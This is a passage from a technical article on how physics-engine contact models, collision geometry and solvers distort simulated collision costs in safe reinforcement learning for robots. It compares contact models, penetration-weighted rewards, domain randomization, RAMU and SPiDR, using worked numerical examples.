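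The force can act across the gap only if collision detection reports the pair before they touch, as it does when a designer sets a detection buffer in MuJoCo. Otherwise, the model can produce a false force when they touch. If a 2 kg link moving parallel to the shelf at 1 m/s just grazes it, the exact law gives no force because the link isn't approaching the shelf. The cone model requires the link to leave the shelf at 0.8 times its remaining sliding speed, which takes an impulse of nearly 1 newton-second. Over a 5 ms step, that is about 195 newtons, almost the same force as it would take to stop the link in one step if it hit the shelf head-on at 0.5 m/s. MuJoCo and Drake also soften their contacts, which reduces this force.

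### Friction that doesn't oppose the slide

RaiSim's model removes the gap by requiring a sliding contact to stay on the surface, but the friction force then no longer points exactly against the motion. It removes too little energy, so objects slide too fast and too far. In a cluttered cupboard, a simulated jar may hit something that a real jar would have stopped short of, and the policy learns to avoid a collision that wouldn't happen. RaiSim's solver must also assume whether each contact separates, sticks or slides before it can compute the force, and a run of wrong assumptions can prevent it from reaching a solution.

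A few engines solve the NCP itself. Beker and colleagues list Dojo, Simple and Kamino, and Kamino runs many simulations at once on a graphics card. None of the algorithms they describe for the exact problem is guaranteed to reach a solution from any starting point. Choosing such an engine removes a known error in the physics, but the designer has to check at each step how close the solver came to a solution.

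### Point contacts and twisting

In all four models, a contact force acts at a single point and has one normal and two sideways components, so it can't resist twisting about the normal. A real fingertip can resist twisting because it flattens against the object and friction acts over the whole flattened patch. If the pressure is even over a patch of radius $r$, the patch resists a torque of up to $\tfrac{2}{3}\mu f_n r$.

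Suppose two fingers grip a 200-gram spoon 10 cm from its centre of mass. The spoon's weight exerts a torque of about 0.2 newton-metres around the grip. If each finger presses with 50 newtons over a patch 5 mm in radius, and the friction coefficient is 0.8, the two patches can resist 0.27 newton-metres, and the spoon stays level. If the simulator instead models each finger's contact as a single point, the spoon swings down and may hit the shelf. The policy is then penalized for a collision that wouldn't happen on hardware.

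Some physics engines, including MuJoCo, let a designer add a separate resistance to twisting. It is more common to let surfaces touch at several points, where sideways forces can together resist a twist. Flat objects usually get several contact points anyway, one near each corner. But with several points, the laws of contact may not determine how much force each one carries.

### How a solver divides a load

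A square table that weighs 100 newtons stands on four legs. The leg forces have to add up to 100 newtons, and they must not tip the table about either horizontal axis. That makes three conditions for four unknown forces. Going round the table, every solution has the form

$$25 + s,\quad 25 - s,\quad 25 + s,\quad 25 - s,$$

where $s$ can be anything from −25 to 25 newtons. With $s = 0$, each leg carries 25 newtons. With $s = 25$, two opposite legs carry 50 newtons each and the other two carry nothing. The table stands equally still in both cases. But if a force score allows 40 newtons per contact, the even division costs nothing and the uneven one exceeds the limit at two legs, by 10 newtons each, in every time step.

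Sideways forces can be undetermined too. The four feet of a standing robot might all push outwards against the floor without moving the robot, as long as the pushes cancel. If each foot carries 25 newtons and $\mu$ is 0.8, the outward push can reach 20 newtons, which raises the total force at each foot from 25 to 32 newtons. Le Lidec and colleagues call these cancelling forces internal forces, and warn that they may not match what force sensors on a real robot would measure.

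When the physical laws don't determine how force is divided among contacts, the solver's numerical method does. Projected Gauss-Seidel, which adjusts one contact at a time, gives an answer that depends on the order of the contacts and the forces it starts from. Engines usually start from the previous step's forces to save time, so a robot can reach the same pose by two routes and register different contact forces there. In a CMDP, the cost is supposed to depend only on the state of the robot and its surroundings and on the action taken. Here it also depends on forces stored in the solver, which the policy can't observe.

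A softened solver such as MuJoCo's always has a single answer. According to Beker and colleagues, the regularisation term selects the forces with the smallest weighted sum of squares. If all the forces are weighted equally, dividing the table's load evenly gives $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$ and the uneven division gives $2 \times 50^2 = 5{,}000$, so the solver chooses the even one. Some rigid-contact solvers, which account for all the contacts together, also seem to avoid internal forces. Le Lidec's team observed this in tests but did not prove it.

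A solver's unique answer can still be wrong, because the weight on each leg of a real table depends on tiny irregularities. Suppose the top is rigid and each leg has a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m. If one leg is a tenth of a millimetre short, it and the leg diagonally opposite carry nothing, and the other two carry 50 newtons each. The supposedly bad solution, which puts all the weight on two legs, is then correct. No simulator has such precise measurements for every shelf and table a robot will meet, so a limit on the force at each separate contact point is unreliable even with a perfect solver.

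A designer can avoid the problem by adding up the forces on a body and comparing the total with the threshold. The total on the table is then 100 newtons, however the engine divides the force among contacts. But opposing forces cancel in the sum, so it can hide a pinch, and summing doesn't help if several links share the load and each has its own limit.

Regularisation also makes objects creep when they should stay put, because a regularised contact can carry a sideways load only while it slips. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slides downwards however hard the fingers squeeze. A jar held in a gripper for a long simulated task might sink until it touches the shelf and adds to the collision cost.

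### Collision shapes that widen or hide obstacles

Collision detection uses simplified shapes in place of the visible ones, because tests between simple convex shapes are fast. A robot's link is often represented by a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. Suppose the link is a square bar, 60 mm on each side. A capsule that encloses it needs a radius of about 42 mm, so it extends 12 mm beyond each flat face. The bar would fit through a 75 mm opening with 7.5 mm to spare on either side, but the capsule is about 85 mm across and can't get through. If the designer shrinks the capsule until it is flush with the faces, the bar's corners stick out of it by 12 mm and can hit things without the simulator registering a collision.

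A cost function based on distance avoids most of the problems with forces, but it is still affected by errors in the collision geometry. If a collision capsule is 12 mm too wide, the measured clearance is 12 mm too small, and changing the solver, friction model or time step won't correct it.

Designers can split an obstacle with hollows into convex pieces, as in the cupboard built from panels. A coarse split may still fill in small hollows, such as the hole in a mug's handle, and a finger that should fit through would then collide. Beker and colleagues describe two alternatives to splitting: testing the mesh's triangles directly, or storing the distance to the surface as a function of position. Small parts that the designer leaves out, such as a hook or a cable, never produce a collision.

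For a collision limit, simulating obstacles as too large is safer than making them too small or leaving them out. A policy trained with undersized or missing obstacles can meet its limit in simulation and still steer a real arm into the real objects. Oversized obstacles make the policy keep more clearance than it needs, so it may fail at tasks in tight spaces.

### Early comparisons between engines

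In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, the best-known attempt to rank the engines. Besides running the grasping-hand test that Abuelsamen recounts, they measured how consistent each engine was with itself. They ran each simulation with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond, used the result as that engine's reference, and measured how far the bodies' positions strayed from it over short stretches with longer steps, up to 32 ms.

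Erez and colleagues found that their own engine, MuJoCo, performed best in the tests with robots. It computed 14,500 updates a second for a falling humanoid, compared with 9,100 for ODE, but only 3,600 for a heap of 27 loose capsules, compared with ODE's 23,700. They concluded that each engine performs best on the kind of system its developers designed it for.

We can infer little about collision costs from this. The consistency test would detect the gap in the cone model, which shrinks with the time step, but not the excess friction of a pyramid, which is the same at every step length and so is also in the reference. The test also compared positions, so the table with two idle legs would have passed. Every object was a sphere, a capsule or a flat floor, so the comparison left out errors from approximating real shapes.

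In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) tuned Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE to match a case with a known solution as closely as possible, then ran a more complex simulation. Small changes in the starting conditions sometimes altered the order of contacts, and the simulation could end with a vastly different result. This sensitivity affects a limit on the average cost over many runs less than it affects the cost of any one run. A mismatch between one simulated collision and one real one therefore isn't good evidence against an engine.

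The engines have since changed too much for either study to be a guide to choosing one now. In 2015, Erez and colleagues could get Bullet's new method of representing robots by their joint angles to work reliably only without contact. That method later became Bullet's default. PhysX and Drake gained new contact solvers, and RaiSim, Dojo, Simple and Kamino appeared. More recently, Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the main contact models and solvers in a single program, with the same collision detection and equations of motion, so that they could trace a difference in behavior to the contact model or its solver.

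## The case for more accurate contact models

A collision cost computed from simulated force can't be more accurate than that force. One group of researchers therefore wants to improve the contact model first, arguing that no training method can recover information the physics engine never produced. If a simulated shelf is so soft that a hard bump stays under the force threshold, for instance, nothing in training can mark that bump as harmful.

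In *Necessity for More Realistic Contact Simulation* (2020), Zhang argued that robots that rely on touch need better contact simulation before transfer to hardware is worth discussing. Zhang's main complaint was that engines apply contact forces at single points, while real forces spread over an area. Le Lidec and colleagues concluded from their experiments that some common approximations "can severely widen the reality gap" (the sim-to-real gap).

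The case for more accurate contact models is strongest for structural errors, which no choice of parameters can fix. A wrong friction coefficient is a parametric error, which a designer can address by measuring the coefficient or training on a range of values. Approximating the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid is a structural error, because changing the coefficient doesn't make the pyramid round.

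An inaccurate engine could still produce a safe policy if it overestimated every contact force. A policy that met the collision limit in simulation would then probably meet it on hardware too, though it would be more cautious than necessary. But engines err in both directions. A pyramidal approximation of the friction cone can make friction too high, while a soft contact or a long time step can make impact forces too low.

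### Comparing contact models in one program

Le Lidec's team first used their shared program to simulate a cube sliding across a plane, a case with a known solution. With the linear model the cube veered sideways, and with the cone model it bounced. RaiSim's model came closer but removed too little energy. Only solving the exact problem, the NCP, gave a result close to the known solution.

They then pulled a 1 kg cube with a force that rose from 0 to 20 newtons over a second, and repeated the run with longer time steps. The cone model, which leaves a gap under sliding objects, was the most sensitive to the time step. The cube's energy changed only slightly under the NCP and RaiSim's model.

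An exact contact model doesn't help if the solver can't reach a solution. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 gram cube, every solver that adjusts one contact at a time failed, including the one for the nonlinear complementarity problem (NCP). Solvers that treat all the contacts together worked. A mass ratio of a million is extreme, but a heavy arm pressing on a light glass is a milder case of the same problem.

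To compare the solvers' speed, the team pushed a standing four-legged robot and a standing humanoid, and dropped a ball into a robot hand. The one-at-a-time solvers reached a rough answer quickly but, in the more complex scenes, stalled before reaching high precision. The others needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computation. Starting each solve from the previous step's forces narrowed the difference in time considerably. The timings aren't quite comparable because the solvers stopped at different levels of accuracy.

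The last experiment, the closest to a real application, simulated a four-legged robot, Solo-12, walking under model predictive control, which repeatedly replans the motion using a model of the robot. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground with a coefficient of 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, its speed under the cone model and RaiSim's model differed significantly from its speed under the NCP. The NCP solver sometimes reached its iteration limit on this ground before finding a solution.

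So the contact model can change what a robot does, at least when its feet slip. The experiment can't show which model is closest to reality, because the team used the NCP as the reference and didn't run a real robot. The team also didn't measure a collision cost. Le Lidec and colleagues found no approach fully satisfactory, and they consider less accurate simulation already valuable for reinforcement learning if the error is under control.

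### Contact over a patch

Drake's developers address Zhang's complaint about single points with a model they call hydroelastic contact. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (Masterjohn, Guoy and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to engines that use fixed time steps.

Before the simulation starts, Drake assigns each soft object an imaginary pressure that is zero at the surface and rises towards the middle. The user sets the highest value, called the hydroelastic modulus. When two objects overlap, the engine finds the surface inside the overlap where their pressures are equal. This surface, the contact patch, consists of small flat polygons. Each polygon pushes the objects apart with a force equal to its area times the pressure at its centre.

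The solver also needs to know how this force will change during the time step. It therefore treats each polygon as a spring with stiffness

$$k = A\,\frac{g_1 g_2}{g_1 + g_2},$$

where $A$ is the polygon's area and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the rates at which pressure rises with depth in the two objects. If one object is rigid, the fraction is simply the other object's $g$.

Suppose our 2 kg link carries a pad 20 mm thick with a modulus of 1,000,000 pascals. The pressure peaks 10 mm below the surface, so $g$ is 100,000,000 pascals per metre. If 4 square centimetres of the pad land flat on a rigid shelf, the stiffness is 40,000 N/m, and the force in a 0.5 m/s bump peaks at about 141 newtons (ignoring damping). If only 1 square centimetre lands on the shelf, the stiffness is 10,000 N/m and the force peaks at 71 newtons.

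The smaller patch halves the force but doubles the pressure, from about 0.35 to 0.7 megapascals. A designer worried about dents or bruises might prefer to limit the pressure. A point-contact model with a fixed stiffness would give the same force in both cases and couldn't be used to calculate pressure.

A contact patch can also resist twisting. Masterjohn and colleagues tested this with a simulated US quarter that slides and spins at once. Theory predicts that as the coin comes to rest, the ratio of its sliding speed to the speed of its rim approaches 0.653, regardless of how the coin started moving. The simulation came within 1.3 percent of that value. In another test, a soft gripper held a spatula steady when it squeezed hard and let the spatula rotate when it loosened its grip.

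More accurate contact models use many more contacts. In a simulated pancake-flipping task, the coarsest meshes produced an average of 230 contacts per step, and the finest about 1,500. Solver time grew roughly as the 1.3 power of the number of contacts, so the solver takes about eleven times as long with the finest meshes as with the coarsest. The robot flipped the pancake at every resolution, so coarse meshes are good enough for that task, but the experiment didn't test whether they are accurate enough for a force limit. According to *Hydrosoft* (2025), the original pressure-field model also lacked static friction, and a later version that added it has been computationally demanding to use for planning.

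The method may produce no contact force when a thin object sinks too deep into a soft one, because there may be no surface where their pressures are equal. A wire or the edge of a shelf could still pass through the soft object, especially with long time steps.

### Stiffness that doesn't depend on mass

A solver can still distort a contact whose stiffness is right, as MuJoCo does by making softness depend on mass. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (Castro, Permenter and Han, 2021) uses the same kind of convex optimization problem as MuJoCo, but bases the softness on the materials. Its solver, SAP, is part of Drake.

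For a link moving straight at a shelf, without friction or damping, a problem of this kind reduces to finding the velocity $u$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 m\,(u - v_{\text{free}})^2 + \tfrac12 k\,\max\big(0,\,-\phi - u\,\Delta t\big)^2.$$

Here $v_{\text{free}}$ is the velocity the link would have at the end of the step without contact, and $\phi$ is the gap at the start. The first term grows as contact moves the link's velocity away from $v_{\text{free}}$. The second is the energy stored in the spring at the end of the step. Their sum has a single minimum, where the spring force accounts exactly for the change in the link's momentum. The stiffness $k$ doesn't depend on the mass, so with short steps the peak force grows with mass as it would on a real spring.

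Long time steps can make the simulated peak force too low even when the stiffness is correct. On a shelf with a stiffness of 2,000,000 N/m, our link should reach a peak of 1,000 newtons. If we apply the formula from the moment of first touch, the peak is about 190 newtons with 5 ms steps, 500 with 1 ms steps and 925 with 0.1 ms steps. The simulation remains stable in all three cases, so the designer gets no warning of the error.

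Castro and colleagues also describe a more accurate two-stage time step. Their solver treats sticking contacts exactly, but sliding objects still float above the surface, as in MuJoCo.

### Exact friction on graphics cards

Learning needs thousands of simulations at once, which in practice requires graphics cards. In 2026 two groups built exact friction solvers for Newton, the engine that runs on these cards. Both use a correction that de Saxcé and Feng published in 1998. It cancels the cone model's false separation by adding a term proportional to the sliding speed, but this makes the problem non-convex.

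Song, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A Splitting Architecture for Exact Reduced Coulomb Friction*, get around this by alternating between two steps. They first calculate the sliding speeds from a guess at the forces, hold the correction fixed and solve the remaining convex problem. They then adjust the forces for the change in sliding speed and repeat. They have no proof that the method always reaches a solution, but they report that it works in practice.

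In their tests, a cube that friction should have held on a slope crept downhill in MuJoCo. A house of 26 cards stayed standing with their solver but collapsed in MuJoCo before anything hit it. A ball with heavy backspin flew off the floor in MuJoCo instead of rolling back.

These comparisons test MuJoCo under unfavorable conditions. Song and colleagues used steps of 1/60 of a second, more than three times the 5 ms in our examples, and the cone model's error shrinks as the step gets shorter. The surface of the ball initially slid over the floor at 54 m/s, far faster than objects slide in a kitchen. The creeping cube is more relevant, since robots often need things to stay where they put them.

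Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues (2026), from Disney Research and NVIDIA, describe the other solver in *Kamino*. They dropped simulated robots to the floor under random motor torques. For a robot modelled on the snowman Olaf, median penetration was about 270 times smaller in Kamino than in MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for graphics cards. For a bare pair of legs, it was about eight times smaller.

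Such figures provide little evidence about impacts, however, because Tsounis and colleagues reported medians and 90th percentiles to filter out moments when a fast impact drove a body into the ground. Those moments produced large errors in every solver. On the pair of legs, the 90th-percentile error in the contact equations was 0.443 for Kamino and 0.440 for MuJoCo Warp. A collision limit is supposed to prevent fast impacts, and these results give no sign that the exact solver handles them better.

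Kamino is also much slower. In simulations of BDX, a small walking robot, it produced 240,000 samples per second, while MuJoCo Warp produced 6.1 million. At those rates, 100 million samples take about seven minutes in Kamino and 16 seconds in MuJoCo Warp. A walking policy trained in Kamino performed about as well as earlier ones trained in PhysX, so the extra accuracy brought no obvious gain for that task. Disney's team ran policies on the real BDX and Olaf robots but calls its hardware validation modest.

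### Discounting attempts with deep penetration

A simpler approach leaves the engine unchanged and gives less weight to the least reliable simulated results during training. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with about half a millimetre of clearance. In simulation, a policy can collect reward by pushing a peg partly through the wall of the hole, which won't work with a real hole.

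After each attempt, their program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the greatest depth $d$ to which any of them entered the wall. If $d$ exceeds 1 mm, the training ignores the attempt. Otherwise it multiplies the attempt's total reward by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a length that the designer chooses. The factor is 1 for an attempt without penetration and falls towards zero as the peg goes deeper.

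Tang and colleagues compared the full method, discarding alone, weighting alone and neither. They tested each version with five random seeds and 1,000 simulated attempts per seed. The full method succeeded in 85 to 88 percent of attempts, even when they counted only insertions with less than half a millimetre of penetration. None of the other three versions exceeded 40 percent, with or without that limit. It's surprising that neither discarding nor weighting helped much on its own.

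This comparison took place entirely in simulation. On the real arm, the complete system inserted parts in 100 of 120 attempts, but it also included a new reward, a training curriculum and a controller that corrects steady errors, so we can't tell how much the penetration check contributed. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. Both involve friction, which the team suggests simulating more accurately.

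To work with a collision limit, the method would have to apply the weight only to the reward and count every collision in full. If training discards every attempt with deep penetration, the hardest collisions never count toward the limit. Similarly, if an attempt has a weight of 0.3 and the same weight applies to its collision, only 30 percent of that collision counts.

NVIDIA's assembly benchmark uses a similar penalty, but few others seem to have adopted the idea, at least in work on robot hands. Abuelsamen found no paper in that area that even reported penetration during training.

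### Slow solvers and unknown materials

Critics of this approach can fairly object that many tasks don't need enough accuracy to justify a 25-fold slowdown. Longer time steps may recover some of the lost speed. For an animated figure with many linked joints, Tsounis and colleagues could use steps of 5 ms in Kamino, while MuJoCo Warp needed steps of 0.2 ms. But longer steps don't help much with a force limit, because the impact force a rigid solver reports depends on the step length.

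A designer could instead train in a fast engine and check the finished policy in an accurate one. A thousand ten-second test runs with 1 ms steps require ten million steps, which would take Kamino about 42 seconds if each of its samples is one step. The check can show that a policy breaks its limit, but it doesn't fix the policy.

The other objection is that a better equation still needs parameters. *HydroelasticTouch* (2025), which simulates touch sensors with Drake's pressure-field method, needs a modulus, a dissipation value and two friction coefficients for an object. Nobody has these numbers for every shelf in every home. Since peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, a tenfold uncertainty in stiffness produces about a threefold uncertainty in force. If the shelf's stiffness is between 200,000 and 2,000,000 N/m, the peak force of our link's bump could be anywhere from 316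 to 1,000 newtons.

A designer can address the stiffness problem by putting a soft pad on the robot and measuring the pad's stiffness. When two springs press against each other, the softer one largely determines the combined stiffness. With a pad of 20,000 N/m on the link, the peak force stays between 95 and 100 newtons across the same range of shelves. For stiffness, the accurate model then needs only one careful measurement, on a part the designer controls.

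A pad doesn't solve the problem for friction, which depends on both surfaces and on whether they are wet, dusty or worn. Tang and colleagues chose not to randomize the physics in training because they already knew their system's dynamics well, which is reasonable for a workstation with known parts. In someone's kitchen, a designer may know little more than a plausible range for the friction coefficient, and an exact solver can't narrow that range.

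## The case for training across many wrong simulators

If nobody knows how slippery or stiff a particular kitchen shelf is, no single simulator setting will be right for it. A second group of researchers accepts this and trains the policy in many simulators, each wrong in a different way. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a survey, states the underlying assumption that a policy that copes with sufficiently diverse training environments is more likely to work in the real one. For collisions, the strongest version of this view is that a policy should stay within its collision limit in every simulator that could plausibly resemble the real robot and its surroundings. The designer then needs a range for each unknown quantity instead of an exact value, and a fast, approximate engine may be good enough.

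### Domain randomization step by step

The usual method is domain randomization. The designer lists the quantities that might be wrong in the simulator, such as masses, friction coefficients, motor strength and sensor delays, and gives each a range. At the start of each training run, the program draws a value for every quantity and sets up a simulator with those values. The policy acts in it until the run ends, and the next run gets a new draw. If $\xi$ stands for the drawn values and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected reward under them, training looks for

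$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big].$$

The policy normally doesn't observe $\xi$, so it has to find behavior that works reasonably well across the whole range.

Choosing the parameter ranges takes most of the work. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies for a seven-joint Sawyer arm entirely in simulation, but used data from the real arm to set the ranges. They started with educated guesses, looking up typical friction values because friction is hard to measure. They then ran a fixed motion several times on the real arm and in the randomized simulators, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated paths varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they tried the policies on the arm and allowed themselves up to two more adjustments. There were 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and the tuning took several days.

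### Friction varies, but stiffness usually doesn't

In their study of simulated impacts, Acosta and colleagues noted that researchers rarely randomize any contact parameter except friction. Newer work on legged robots has changed this only a little. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which trains a small two-legged robot under constraints, varies the ground's friction and unevenness. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), on four-legged robots, draws foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1 and also varies restitution and body mass, but doesn't list contact stiffness or damping. Sometimes the physics engine limits what researchers can vary. Acosta's team found that Isaac Gym didn't let users change its contact softness.

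These choices make sense for walking, where slipping is a major danger, but they are poorly suited to a force limit. Suppose our 2 kg link presses on the shelf with 50 newtons while it scrapes along. Randomizing the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.1 varies the total contact force from 54 to 74 newtons. But if the link hits the shelf head-on at 0.5 m/s, friction doesn't affect the peak force, which is the same in every simulator. Varying the stiffness from 20,000 to 2,000,000 N/m would vary that peak from 100 to 1,000 newtons, and a policy with a 150-newton threshold would learn that this bump exceeds its limit on some shelves.

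### Why an average limit is unsafe

The simplest way to add a collision limit is to average the cost over the simulators, just as training averages the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d.$$

Suppose half the simulators have a soft shelf, where the policy's collision cost is 0, and half have a stiff one, where it is 20. The average is 10, so the policy meets a limit of 10 even though its cost is twice that in half the simulators. The Lagrange multiplier stops raising the penalty for collisions once the average reaches 10, so training no longer pushes the policy to lower its cost around stiff shelves. A real household keeps the same shelf from day to day, and if that shelf is stiff, the robot exceeds the limit for as long as it works there.

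As and colleagues show with an example that training can also produce an unsafe policy when all the simulators agree with each other and are nearly right. A robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step. In simulation, the first action leads there 55 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, but the real figures are 60 and 55 percent. If the cost limit corresponds to a 55 percent chance of reaching that state, training picks the first action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. With a discount factor of 0.99, that action's real cost is 59.4, above the limit of 54.45. Only the second action is safe, and no reweighting of the simulators would lead training to choose it.

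### Worst-case and risk-averse limits

A robust CMDP replaces the averages with worst cases:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi} J_\xi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\xi} C_\xi(\pi) \le d.$$

The policy with costs of 0 and 20 now fails, because its worst cost is 20. The worst simulator is hard to find because it changes whenever the policy changes, so the search has to continue throughout training. The simulator with the highest cost also may not be the one with the lowest reward. Some methods approximate the search with an adversary, a second learned policy that occasionally takes over and chooses harmful actions.

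RAMU, short for risk-averse model uncertainty, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to the bad possibilities without requiring the policy to satisfy the very worst one. Their method needs only one simulator. For each recorded time step, it generates five variants of what happened by stretching or shrinking each component of the change in state by up to 20 percent. It estimates the future cost from each variant, sorts the estimates from highest to lowest, and gives the $i$-th of the $n$ estimates the weight

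$$w_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right), \qquad g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + 0.75\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With five variants, the costliest gets 46 percent of the weight and the others get 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent. If we applied the same rule once to the soft and stiff shelves, the stiff half would get 77 percent of the weight. The policy's cost would come to 15.5, well over the limit of 10.

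Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to keeping the average cost under the limit for a set of reweighted distributions over the variants. The protection doesn't extend to variants that had zero probability in the original distribution, because reweighting can make a rare variant common but can't add a new one.

The policies were trained on five simulated tasks, including robot walking and running, and tested in altered versions of the same simulators. The table gives the share of tests in which the policy stayed within its limit, and its reward relative to that of ordinary constrained training.

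| Training method | Met the limit | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training, one simulator | 51% | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization over the parameter that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 |
| RAMU with risk-averse weights | 80% | 1.08 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 |

Risk aversion lowered the reward by about 5 percent compared with the better version of domain randomization. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) protects against worst-case dynamics instead. Its method met the limit in 87 percent of tests, compared with 80 percent for RAMU, but earned a slightly lower reward. In these simulations, caution reduced the reward only a little, but even the most cautious method broke its limit in about one test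 out of eight.

The two rows for domain randomization are more troubling, because randomizing the wrong parameter was hardly better than not randomizing at all. A designer who varies friction when the real uncertainty is in stiffness may get the same result. RAMU doesn't require the designer to name the parameter, but its variants change only where the robot goes next, not the cost of the current step, so if the engine computes 100 newtons for a bump that would really produce 1,000, RAMU still uses the 100-newton figure.

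### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

*SPiDR*, the method from which we took the definition of the CMDP, keeps domain randomization and makes the cost more pessimistic. As and colleagues begin with a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D_\xi(s,a)$ measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state is from what would happen in reality after action $a$ in state $s$. (Formally, it is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we would have to move the simulated outcomes to match the real ones.) We average it over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. The constant $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The factor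 $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$, is there because a small error at every step can build up into a large difference in cost.

A policy is therefore safe in reality if the whole right-hand side stays below the limit. Nobody can compute $D_\xi$ without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators as a substitute. Given the same state and action, $n$ randomized simulators predict next states $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The disagreement is the sum of the variances of their components:

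$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}), \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses, not the Lagrange multiplier. Training proceeds as in ordinary domain randomization, except that at each time step the program also simulates the policy's action from the same state in the $n$ other simulators and adds $\lambda v$ to the cost. Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy on this higher cost. In As and colleagues' tests, eight simulators were enough, and even 32 slowed training only slightly.

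Suppose four simulators differ in how bouncy the shelf is, with restitution coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When the link moves through empty space, all four predict the same next state and the penalty is zero. When it hits the shelf at 0.5 m/s, they predict that it rebounds at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 m/s. The variance is about 0.0031, so with $\lambda = 320$ the penalty is 1, the same value that a simple contact indicator gives the collision. Both the penalty and the indicator then train the policy to avoid the shelf.

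In SPiDR, As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a penalty at least as large as the true error meets the safety limit in reality. The algorithm's penalty is only an estimate of that error, so the guarantee is weaker than it first appears. A second theorem relates the estimate to the true error, but it assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators and that the simulators always disagree by some minimum amount. The safety proof also requires future cost to change smoothly with the state. This assumption is doubtful near contact, because lowering a link's path by 2 mm can turn a near miss with the edge of a shelf into a collision.

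The designer must also choose $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend picking a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost, trying the largest value on the real robot first, and lowering it until the real cost comes close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, even the first deployment is safe, and hardware data is used only to improve performance. But to judge what is large enough, the designer needs some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

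### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots. The first was a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without driving through obstacles or leaving its arena. In five trials, SPiDR met the limit. Ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real car. It also did worse at the task because the car often overshot the goal, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly.

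It is simpler to lower the limit during training and leave the cost unchanged. When the team tried this on the real car with training limits of 7.5 and 0, real costs fell but stayed too high. With a limit of 0, the algorithm never found a policy that complied, even in simulation. A lower limit also adds the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR adds most of it where the simulators disagree.

The second robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. In ten trials per policy, SPiDR met its limit on the real robot, while domain randomization didn't. The result was the same when the team changed the learning algorithm. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward from simulation to hardware, so the additional safety didn't noticeably harm the robot's walking.

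RAMU, by comparison, followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. This figure measures success at walking, not compliance with the limit. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because As and colleagues trained RAMU with its default settings in a single simulator, without domain randomization. They acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomization, but they didn't test the combination.

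Neither robot had a limit on contact force. The car's cost at each step was its kinetic energy if its position lay inside one of three circular obstacles, plus 1 if it was outside the arena. A motion-capture system measured the position. This cost treats a fast crash as worse than a gentle touch, but it depends on speed and location, not on a contact model. On the Go1, the cost was 1 whenever any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. This was partly to prevent the legs from hitting each other, but As and colleagues chose joint angles because the robot measures them accurately. The experiments are good evidence that penalizing disagreement can make a limit hold on hardware, at least for costs that a robot or camera system can measure directly, but they don't show that it works for an impact force.

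In one of the six simulated tests, a version of Safety Gym, the cost included touching vases and knocking them away at speed. SPiDR met the limit there, as in the other five tests, while domain randomization failed in all six. But between training and testing, the team changed only the robot's mass, joint damping and motor strength, and kept the contact model and its settings the same.

### When all the simulators share an error

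The main objection to this approach is that changing a simulator's parameters doesn't change its equations. If a thousand simulators all use the same contact model, their results can be similar and still wrong.

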